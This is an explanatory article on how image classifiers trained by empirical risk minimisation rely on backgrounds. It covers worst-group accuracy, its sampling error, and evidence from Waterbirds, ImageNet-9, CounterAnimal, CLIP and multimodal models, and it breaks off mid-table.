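# Background reliance in image classifiers trained by empirical risk minimisation, and the worst-group accuracy gap

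## What is the worst-group accuracy gap, and how is it measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers build one by running a neural network on many pictures with known labels and adjusting its weights, the network's internal numbers, until the outputs match the labels. This procedure doesn't specify which part of a picture the label refers to. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) point out in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that in ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, most pictures of a fish called a tench show a fisherman holding it. A network can therefore use the fisherman to predict the label "tench".

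Relying on the background does little harm while new pictures resemble the old ones. The errors occur on exceptions, such as a tench in open water or a seabird in a forest, which are so rare that they barely lower overall accuracy. Researchers expose the problem by sorting the test pictures into groups and scoring each group separately. The worst-group accuracy gap is the difference between a classifier's average accuracy and its accuracy on its worst group.

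### Standard training and the standard network

The usual way of setting the weights is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given N training pictures x₁, …, x_N with labels y₁, …, y_N, ERM selects the model f with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

The loss L penalises wrong or uncertain answers. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) uses this form of ERM with the most common penalty, cross-entropy. For a single picture, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so it is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Every picture has the same weight, 1/N, whatever it shows.

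Most experiments on this problem use a ResNet-50, a convolutional image network with fifty layers. The layers before the last one form a feature extractor, which turns the image x into a list of numbers φ(x), the features. The last layer is linear and computes the class scores Wφ(x) + b, where each score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Information the extractor captures about the bird or its background can affect the prediction only through the weights in W.

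For these tests, researchers usually take a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer with one that has an output for each class in the new task, and continue training on the new images. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still starts from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and uses worst-group accuracy as its main measure.

### Features, groups and the worst group

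A core feature defines the label, as the bird does in a picture labelled "waterbird". A spurious feature, such as the water behind the bird, is correlated with the label in the training data but does not define it. It is called spurious because changing the background would not change the label. The correlation itself is real in the training pictures, and a model that uses it will classify most of them correctly.

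A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The majority groups have the usual pairing of label and background (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), and the minority groups don't. A group label records which group a picture belongs to. The builders of a constructed dataset already know the group labels because they chose the backgrounds. For ordinary photographs, somebody has to add the labels, and Chakraborty and colleagues consider the time and expense a main obstacle to methods that need them.

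Worst-group accuracy is then the lowest of the group accuracies. If group g has n_g test pictures,

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i = y_i\big]$$

where ŷ is the predicted label and the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) gives the same definition, and sets beside it a gentler one, group-balanced accuracy, which is the plain mean of the group accuracies. The worst-group gap is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy.

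Worst-group accuracy uses the minimum of the group accuracies because the minimum is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy when the same four groups appear in unknown proportions. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. The mean of the group accuracies also gives weight to rare groups, but it does not provide this bound. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) makes the same argument for loss rather than accuracy.

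Worst-group accuracy is a floor on a classifier's accuracy only if the mix of pictures within each group stays the same. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group, worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the methods it compared. The floor also covers only the groups that have been defined. UrbanCars, a dataset of cars, has two spurious features, the background and an object placed near the car, and so eight groups. Merging the groups that differ only in the object leaves four, and a classifier that relies on the object can then have a higher worst-group accuracy than it would with all eight.

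### How Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds

The standard test for background reliance is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues assembled from two existing collections. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of bird photographs, each with a species name and a pixel-level mask of the bird. The scenery comes from Places, a database of scene photographs.

They first grouped the species into two classes. Seabirds (albatrosses, gulls, pelicans, puffins and others) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes, mergansers and others) became "waterbirds", and all other species became "landbirds". Then they used the masks to cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto either a water background (ocean or natural lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and gave the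 rest of each class the opposite background.

They kept CUB's official division into training and test pictures, and moved a random 20% of the training pictures into a validation set, used for choosing settings such as the learning rate. In both the validation and test sets, they replaced the 95/5 pairing with an even split, placing half of each class on land and half on water. Chakraborty and colleagues list the resulting counts.

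| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| All | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

These counts conflict with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, who list the groups starting with waterbirds on water and give their sizes as 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057, in that order. That would make waterbirds the larger class and landbirds on water the rarest group. Both versions fit the 95% pairing, so it can't show which is correct. The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset and name waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 pictures.

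The even split of the validation set is more generous than it looks. It contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as a training set four times its size. Sagawa and colleagues say openly that a typical application would not be like this: there the validation pictures would be a random slice of the skewed training data, and they expect that tuning for the worst group would be harder and noisier. They chose the balanced version to compare training methods on stable settings. (Waterbirds also has labelling faults, enough that the 2025 study of hierarchical ambiguity sets reports results on a corrected version too.)

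### A classifier that uses only the background

A classifier whose predictions were based only on the background, with every water background labelled "waterbird" and every land background "landbird", would correctly classify all 3,498 landbirds on land and all 1,057 waterbirds on water in the training set. That is 4,555 of 4,795 pictures, or 95.0%. It would misclassify every picture in each minority group, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0% and its worst-group gap would be 95 points.

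A second classifier that ignored the background and recognised 94% of the birds in every group would be the better bird classifier by any reasonable standard. But its average accuracy on pictures with the same mix of groups as the training set would also be 94%, one percentage point below that of the classifier that uses only the background. Anyone who chose between the two by average accuracy would therefore choose the worse one.

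The smallest group has little effect on average accuracy. A model that misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land but got the rest of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images right would score 98.8% on average and 0% on its worst group. Each group counts toward the average in proportion to its size, which is why, as *Compositional Risk Minimization* remarks, average accuracy is more sensitive to errors in the majority groups. On Waterbirds, the two minority groups together make up 5% of the training data.

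A classifier can have a large gap without relying on the background. One that labels every picture "landbird" ignores the background. It is right on 76.8% of the training pictures, the share that are landbirds, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%, the same as the background-only classifier's. Comparing groups within a class distinguishes the two classifiers. The background-only classifier gets every waterbird on water right and every waterbird on land wrong, while the constant classifier gets both groups wrong. Worst-group accuracy shows where the errors are, but finding their cause requires the other group accuracies or an experiment on the backgrounds.

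### Which average goes into the gap

"Average accuracy" on Waterbirds is ambiguous because the test set has a different mixture of groups from the training set. The background-only classifier gets 2,897 of the 5,794 test pictures right, a raw test average of 50.0%, but it would score 95.0% on new pictures mixed like the training data.

Sagawa and colleagues resolve this by computing the accuracy on each test group and averaging the four figures, weighted by each group's share of the training set. The shares are 73.0% for landbirds on land, 3.8% for landbirds on water, 1.2% for waterbirds on land and 22.0% for waterbirds on water. The result, called adjusted average accuracy, estimates the model's accuracy on new images from the training distribution. ERM is designed to improve this quantity, so it is the fair one to compare with worst-group accuracy. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution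 Shift* (2022) uses the same method.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose a classifier scores 99% on landbirds on land, 80% on landbirds on water, 60% on waterbirds on land and 95% on waterbirds on water.

| Kind of average | Average accuracy | Gap to the worst group (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted to training proportions | 96.9% | 36.9 points |
| Raw test set | 86.8% | 26.8 points |
| Plain mean of the four groups | 83.5% | 23.5 points |

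The classifier and its worst-group accuracy are the same in every row, but the gap shrinks by more than a third from the first row to the last. Average accuracies and gaps from two papers are comparable only if both papers averaged in the same way. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the averaging method, which is one reason to read that column of a results table first.

Papers that report results on Waterbirds usually also report them on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond from non-blond hair, and the spurious feature is the person's gender. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still describes both datasets as widely used benchmarks.

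### The sampling error of a worst-group figure

A worst-group accuracy rests on the pictures of one group, so chance affects it more than it affects an average over thousands. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is p and the test set has n pictures from that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the 642 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set, the binomial standard deviation of the measured accuracy is 1.9 points if the true accuracy is 60% and 1.2 points if it is 90%. Sagawa and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 1.9 points for the worst-group accuracy of an ERM model, which is 63.7% compared with an average accuracy of 97.0%. The 95% interval for the worst-group accuracy is roughly 60% to 67%, so the sampling error is small compared with the 33-point gap.

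The same formula shows why the test set splits backgrounds evenly. If Sagawa and colleagues had kept the 95/5 pairing, the test set would have contained about 64 waterbirds on land, and the standard error at 60% accuracy would have been about 6 points. CelebA consists of real photographs, so its smallest group can't be enlarged by compositing images. Its test set has 180 blond men, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points at 90% accuracy and 3.7 at 50%.

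Sampling error is a serious problem when comparing two good methods. If both have a worst-group accuracy of 90%, measured on separate samples of 642 pictures, the difference between the two figures has a standard error of 1.7 points, so a lead of less than about 3 points would prove little. In practice both methods are tested on the same pictures and tend to misclassify many of the same ones, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The gain in precision depends on how much their errors overlap, which a table of accuracies does not show.

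The "±" in most results tables measures the spread across training runs, not sampling error. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) trained each model three times. For ERM on Waterbirds, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across runs was 4.2 points, larger than the sampling error. For their own method, it was 0.1 points around a mean of 89.5%. This shows only that training is repeatable, because all three runs used the same test images. It doesn't include the variation that comes from which birds ended up in the test set. At 89.5%, that sampling error is 1.2 points if the worst group is one of the waterbird groups and 0.6 if it is one of the landbird groups.

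Taking the minimum over groups also biases the measured gap upward. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90% in all four Waterbirds groups, the measured accuracies will scatter around 90% and the lowest will average about 89%, so the classifier will seem to have a gap of about one point when it has none. The bias grows with more groups or smaller ones. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) finds the same upward bias in common measures of performance differences between groups, and warns that it can lead people to correct negligible disparities. For an ordinary ERM model on Waterbirds, the bias is tiny compared with the real gap. It matters more once a method has brought the four groups close together, because part of the last point or two of gap may then come from the bias.

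## Do standard classifiers really use the background?

To show that the background causes a network's errors, an experimenter has to change the background and leave the object alone. A low score on waterbirds on land isn't enough, because a classifier that always predicts "landbird" also scores low on them, and it ignores the background. Much of the early evidence came from photographs in which other things changed along with the background.

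### Animals in unusual places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through ClarifAI, a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" and "pasture", both with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. It labelled a third cow, also by the water, as "mammal". The three pictures were hand-picked, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how often it occurs.

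The same paper contains a proper measurement, made with camera traps. These are fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes, so the background hardly changes between pictures from the same camera. Beery and colleagues collected 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained an Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, on pictures from ten of the cameras, then tested it on pictures those cameras took on other days and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training. It misclassified 19.06% of the animals at the training cameras and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both test sets, so differences in that mix probably don't explain the gap.

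But a new camera changes the lighting and viewing angle as well as the scenery. Beery and colleagues removed most of the scenery by cropping each picture to a box around the animal and training again. The error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. Cropping roughly halved the gap between the two rates, from 22.0 to 11.4 percentage points, but their ratio rose slightly, from 2.2 to 2.4. Cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input, which should improve accuracy at any camera. The experiment shows that accuracy at familiar locations is a poor predictor of accuracy elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the background.

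*The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) points out that most earlier work on camera traps used the same camera locations for training and testing. That work therefore could not have revealed the problem. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the pictures from the Southwest, and others from the African savanna, to study transfer between regions.

### How ImageNet-9 separates the object from its background

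Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, put the same objects on different backgrounds. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) and called the result ImageNet-9. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, for a total of 4,050 test images. They cut out the objects using ImageNet's bounding boxes and GrabCut, an algorithm that traces an object's outline. They also checked the test set by hand and removed cut-outs that were bad or kept a lot of the old background.

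From the original images they made seven altered versions.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle in its place | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Replaced with a repeated strip of background | Unchanged outside the object's box |
| No-FG | Black silhouette in its place | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class |
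| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random image of the next class on the list |

The most informative comparison is between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

Both versions contain the same objects, cut out and pasted in the same way, so they both have rough edges and faint traces of the old scenery. They differ in whether the new background fits the label. About one background in nine still fits by chance in Mixed-Rand, and none does in Mixed-Next. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) applies the same idea to single images, keeping a pair only when both pictures show the same object in the same position.

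Unlike the worst-group gap, the background gap is the difference between two average accuracies. It measures how much accuracy on a typical object falls when its background no longer matches its label.

### What happens to a ResNet-50 when only the background changes

Xiao and colleagues tested two kinds of ResNet-50 produced by standard training. One was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the other on only the nine broad classes, with about four times as many images as the base version of ImageNet-9.

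| Test version | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8% | 43.6% |

With 4,050 test images, the sampling error of either gap is below one point, which is too small to explain either gap. On Mixed-Next, where the background always comes from a different class than the object, the nine-class network's accuracy fell further, to 71.2%.

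From the original images to Mixed-Rand, accuracy falls by 19.9 points for the ImageNet-trained network and 20.7 for the other. However, the ImageNet-trained network loses 13.9 of its 19.9 points when the object is placed on a different background of the right class. That loss may come from the cutting and pasting, or from losing details particular to the original scene, but it can't come from a background of the wrong class. A paper that reports only the drop from original images to Mixed-Rand therefore makes the two networks look equally dependent on backgrounds and overstates how far misleading backgrounds are to blame.

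It is unclear why the ImageNet-trained network depends less on backgrounds. Learning to tell 116 breeds of dog apart might make a network rely more on the dog, since the breeds appear in much the same scenery. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training on the same images with between nine and 144 labels. The gap shrank by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Varying the amount of training data for the nine classes made almost no difference. They suggested that images from ImageNet's other classes might help, but left the question open.

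The 6.0-point figure may not hold on Waterbirds, because further training on its skewed pairing of birds and backgrounds can make the network rely more on the background again.

### How much the background tells a network

Backgrounds alone carry a good deal of information about the label. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on the three versions without objects, and these networks scored between 42% and 49% on the original pictures, compared with 11% for guessing. On test images without objects, they scored between 50% and 71%. The highest score came from No-FG, whose black silhouettes still show the object's shape.

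Some of this success does not come from the scenery. The size of the covered rectangle gives a clue to the size of the object, and a network trained on objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only images. The background-trained networks still scored far higher.

These networks had only backgrounds to learn from, so they show what a network can learn from backgrounds. An ordinary network might ignore that information. The 43.6% in the table above is better evidence that ordinary networks use backgrounds, because it comes from a network that was trained on normal pictures, with the objects in full view, and still learned to recognise backgrounds.

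Xiao and colleagues then estimated how many images a network gets right only with the help of the background, by counting those it classified correctly in the original but incorrectly once the object was on a random background. For a network trained on the smaller base set, this was about 35% of images. That probably overstates background dependence, because the count includes images misclassified due to the cutting and pasting itself. The same network scored 86.0% on the original images, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so more than a third of the net loss occurred even with a background of the right class. The share of images that depend on the background is probably lower for the network trained on four times the data, which lost 20.7 points from Original to Mixed-Rand rather than 32.4.

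Conversely, only about 3% of the unaltered images had backgrounds that misled the network about an object it could otherwise recognise. ImageNet's backgrounds mostly agree with its labels, so a network that uses them usually benefits. Xiao and colleagues don't treat all such use as a fault, noting that people also rely on context, especially when an object is blurred or distorted.

### Why 87.5% is not an error rate

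For each object, Xiao and colleagues searched the backgrounds of other classes for any that would make the network predict the background's class. They found at least one for 87.5% of the objects, which is the study's largest and most quoted number. They rounded it to 88% in the abstract of the version published in 2021.

The figure depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose that each background had a chance of only one in a thousand of defeating a given object, and that the chances were independent. Someone who tried 2,000 backgrounds would then defeat

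$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 86\%$$

of the objects, although a background picked at random would almost never do so. Real backgrounds aren't independent in this way, and some are far more harmful than others. The most effective insect background made a nine-class ResNet-50 answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that weren't insects. Most insect backgrounds succeeded much less often.

The 87.5% figure is the share of objects that the classifier misclassifies on at least one background from a large collection. It is relevant when an adversary might choose the background. The 3% figure is a better guide for ordinary pictures, and the 14.3-point gap is a better guide for pictures with unrelated backgrounds.

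### What heat maps add

A heat map colours each pixel by how strongly it influences some quantity inside the network, usually a class score. Xiao and colleagues print heat maps for two pictures. In both, a network trained on randomised backgrounds gives more weight to the object than the ordinary network does. Two pictures are too few to show that this holds generally, and readers must also judge by eye how much colour on the background is too much.

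Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, turned heat maps into a test. They took an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, whose feature extractor outputs 2,048 numbers per picture, and made a separate heat map for each of these features on every Waterbirds training image. Since they also had an outline of each bird, they could score each feature i by

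$$s_i = \big(\text{mean of } |a_i| \text{ over bird pixels}\big) - \big(\text{mean of } |a_i| \text{ over background pixels}\big)$$

where a_i is the influence of a pixel on the feature. A high score, averaged over the training images, means that the feature responds mainly to the bird.

They then fitted a linear classifier to only the 100 highest-scoring features, discarding the other 95%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.2% to 67.7%, and overall accuracy from 83.1% to 88.0%. Discarding so many features should not have helped if the heat maps had been meaningless. The gain also shows that background features were harming the standard classifier. But much of the harm remained, since the same kind of classifier reached about 83% worst-group accuracy when Darbinyan and colleagues fitted it to data with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds.

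The method failed on DINOv2, a newer network trained on unlabelled images, where keeping the most bird-focused features made the results worse. Darbinyan and colleagues think each DINOv2 feature mixes information about the bird and the background, so selecting features cannot separate the two. A heat map that falls on the bird is therefore weak evidence that a feature contains no information about the water.

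Heat maps are also limited in a more basic way, because they show which parts of an image influenced the network's answer but not what it would have answered if the water had been grass. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) tests the background's effect more directly by adding random noise to a suspected background region and leaving the rest of the picture alone. On a set of loggerhead turtle pictures, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 96.9% to 23.1%. The accuracy of a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and compares them with one another, fell from 76.9% to 46.2%. The turtles are a selected example and noise is an unnatural background, so these drops are weak evidence about the average class, but they do establish that altering that region changed the networks' answers.

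### Are more accurate networks less dependent on backgrounds?

Xiao and colleagues concluded that more accurate models depend less on backgrounds. Among the five ImageNet-trained networks in their main comparison, the least accurate had a background gap of 13.6 points and the most accurate a gap of 7.8. The gap did not always shrink as accuracy rose, since ResNet-50 had the smallest gap, 6.0 points, but ranked third in accuracy. For the five networks trained on the nine classes, the gap fell from 22.0 points for the least accurate to 13.0 for the most accurate.

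The conclusion depends on measuring in percentage points. The strongest nine-class network misclassified 9.0% of Mixed-Same images and 22.0% of Mixed-Rand images, so random backgrounds multiplied its errors by 2.4, compared with 1.9 for the weakest network. Better networks make fewer errors on every version, but the change of background accounts for a larger share of their errors on random backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues also found that more accurate networks tend to do better on images with no object. Networks seem to have improved at both recognising objects and exploiting backgrounds, but faster at recognising objects.

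In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) later tested classifiers on natural photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and sorted the photographs of each animal into an easy group with one background and a hard group with another, such as polar bears on snow and polar bears on grass. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The classifiers tested included networks trained with ImageNet labels in the standard way.

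| Network | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 59.6% | 39.2% | 20.3 points |
| ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 points |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points |
| ConvNeXt-L (modern convolutional network) | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 points |

The trend matches the one on ImageNet-9, and is again weaker when measured as a ratio. ResNet-50's error rate is about 1.8 times as high on the hard group as on the easy group, and ConvNeXt-L's is 1.7 times as high. Standard training with better architectures has clearly reduced the number of animals that networks misclassify in unusual places. It is harder to tell from these numbers whether it has changed how networks weigh the animal against the scenery, particularly since the easy and hard photographs show different animals.

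Newer pretraining doesn't guarantee a smaller background gap. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that, on ImageNet-9, vision transformers with advanced pretraining such as DINOv2 have larger gaps than convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet labels alone with modern recipes. The paper's own model, which is built to mask out the background, has a gap of 2.4 points.

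### CLIP, which learns from captions

CLIP is a family of models that learn from images paired with captions. Training pushes the representation of each image towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each possible label, such as "A photo of a flamingo", and picks the label whose phrase is closest. CLIP's loss and data both differ from those of the ERM recipe, so its results aren't evidence for or against standard training on labels.

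Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal to find CLIP's weaknesses. They tested one CLIP model on each animal and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group. On the finished dataset, the model scored 67.1% on the easy group and 36.9% on the hard group, a drop of 30.2 points. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

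That drop is inflated because the dataset was built from cases where the model had done badly. The results for other CLIP models are a fairer measure. In the table below, the two models marked OpenAI are from the original developer, and the other three were trained on public web data.

| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 points |
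| ViT-B/16 | LAION2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp1B (filtered) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points |

Larger models and more carefully filtered data went with smaller drops, while a larger quantity of data did not reliably help.

Wang and colleagues also report that ImageNet-trained networks are more robust than CLIP on these pictures. In a sense this was bound to happen, because they chose animals and backgrounds that a CLIP model had failed on, and they acknowledge that this tilts the dataset towards CLIP's errors. A dataset built from a ResNet-50's failures might well reverse the ranking. *From What to How* (2025), which tests CLIP on other spurious cues, finds that it is more robust than linear classifiers and that larger CLIP models are more robust than smaller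 ones.

The other doubt about CounterAnimal is whether the background causes the drop at all. To check, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cut out the animals, placed them on plain grey and tested the OpenAI ViT-L/14 again. The difference between easy and hard pictures fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, but it should have vanished if the background were the only cause. The cut-outs came from an automatic segmentation model and were chosen using the correct label, though a method that didn't need the label gave almost the same result, 8.8 points. The background therefore seems to account for a little under half of the drop in this model. The hard photographs are harder for other reasons too, so the drops in either CounterAnimal table shouldn't be read as background reliance alone.

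ImageNet-9 avoids this difficulty because its objects stay the same. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) used it to test three image encoders trained on captioned pictures, one of them with a CLIP-style loss. For each frozen encoder, a linear classifier learned the nine classes from the original images. Compared with the original images, accuracy was 17.2 to 18.7 points lower on Mixed-Rand and 6.0 to 7.0 points lower on Mixed-Same. The difference between these two drops, the background gap, was 11.1 to 12.1 points, not far below the 14.3 points of the nine-class ResNet-50 from 2020. Because the linear classifier was trained on labels in the ordinary way, the gap reflects the encoder and classifier together, not the encoder alone.

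The last layer may matter a good deal. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which compared 89 models, found that CLIP lost much of its robustness when it used a linear classifier trained on ImageNet instead of comparing images with captions. Models also tended to struggle with the same classes. The accuracy lost on each class when its usual cues were missing had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. This suggests that much of the problem lies in the images the models share, or in similar images.

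CLIP also has a gap on Waterbirds, even without training on it. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that a CLIP model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. Since the model wasn't trained on Waterbirds, the 95% pairing of birds and backgrounds in that training set can't explain the gap. The likely source is the web images CLIP was trained on, where ducks mostly appear on ponds. In a similar two-way choice between crabs and spiders, *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) found that CLIP correctly classified only 42% of spiders on a beach, below the 50% expected from guessing.

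Wang and colleagues directly compared CLIP's loss with ERM. They built a dataset of nine kinds of object, each shown on its own background colour 80% of the time, and trained the same pretrained CLIP models on it with each method. When they changed the colours, the models trained with CLIP's loss did not do meaningfully better, even if the training captions had named the background colour. Any robustness CLIP has therefore probably comes more from its data and scale than from its loss.

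### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models take a picture and a question and answer in words. Many use a CLIP-style encoder to process the picture, so they could inherit its reliance on the background. Wang and colleagues tested two early models on CounterAnimal, giving them 20 candidate labels per picture. MiniGPT4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on the easy group to 39.7% on the hard group, and LLaVA 1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%.

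These drops of 8 and 10 points are smaller than CLIP's, but the models started from lower accuracy. LLaVA lost a quarter of its correct answers. The CLIP figures that Wang and colleagues print beside these results are identical to those from the test with 1,000 labels, so the comparison between the two kinds of model isn't valid.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests 15 multimodal models, some of them commercial. Its questions come from errors that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made on existing tests about real pictures. People and language models picked out the errors that seemed to come from a spurious cue, and checked them with synthetic pictures. This left 124 kinds of cue, each with one question about a real picture and ten about synthetic ones. The best model answered 37.1% correctly. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of other cues raised accuracy to 78.4%, which suggests that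 the models could detect the relevant evidence but had not been using it.

Like the 87.5% on ImageNet-9, the 37.1% is not an everyday error rate, because the questions come from a strong model's failures. The cues also include more than backgrounds. Objects that usually appear together can mislead a model in the same way. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that CLIP's accuracy on baby pacifiers fell by 69.1% when there was no baby in the picture.

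The size of the background effect in the multimodal models of 2026 is still uncertain. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that existing evaluations often report a single overall score, which mixes answers based on the object with answers based on its surroundings. Asking the same question about the same object on matching and mismatched backgrounds would separate the two, as this comparison did for ResNet-50.

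## How far does worst-group accuracy fall when the groups are unequal?

Sagawa and colleagues published the first ResNet-50 results on Waterbirds in 2019, in the paper that introduced the dataset. They trained the network to convergence with ERM and ordinary settings, and it correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, the corresponding figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

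The 63.7% quoted earlier for Waterbirds comes from a wider search in the same paper, where the model that did best on the validation set was kept. Even with a balanced validation set for choosing the model, ERM gained less than four points.

### The same images under three training settings

Sagawa and colleagues also tried two kinds of regularisation to keep the network from fitting its training images perfectly. The first was a weight penalty, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where θ is the network's weights. They raised λ from the usual 0.0001 for a ResNet-50 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The second was early stopping, which kept the usual penalty but limited training to a small, fixed number of passes through the training set.

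| ERM setting | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, trained to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% |

With the same Waterbirds images, architecture and loss, worst-group accuracy ranged from 6.7% to 60.0%, while average accuracy stayed high in all three settings. The 6.7% is close to what a classifier that used only the background would get. A network that always answered "landbird" would also fail on waterbirds, but its average accuracy would be only about 77%.

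The strong penalty lowers worst-group accuracy even on the training images. On Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy was 35.7%, or 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Getting the other 36 right would have raised accuracy on the whole training set by 0.75 percentage points. To do that, the network would have needed larger weights, which the penalty discourages, or less reliance on a background cue that is right for 95% of the images. When the goal is to minimise average loss, so small a gain doesn't justify either change. On CelebA, the penalised network misclassified about 60% of its worst training group. If that group was the blond men, it made up 0.9% of the training set, so these errors lowered average training accuracy by about half a percentage point. The network could have done better under the same penalty, since group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss, reached 84.6% worst-group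 accuracy on the Waterbirds test set.

The converged network fails in another way, classifying the rare training images correctly but misclassifying 40% of new images from its worst group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, informally call this memorising, meaning that the network fits the exceptions through details that don't carry over to other images. A perfect training score on the minority groups is therefore weak evidence that the network will classify new images from those groups correctly.

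### Changing how often bird and background match

Kirichenko and colleagues built versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of training images, and used the same method, ERM, to train an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each. The middle column below is an estimate that assumes each version had 1,113 training waterbirds, like the original.

| Matching backgrounds in training | Waterbirds on land in training | Worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images |
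|---|---|---|
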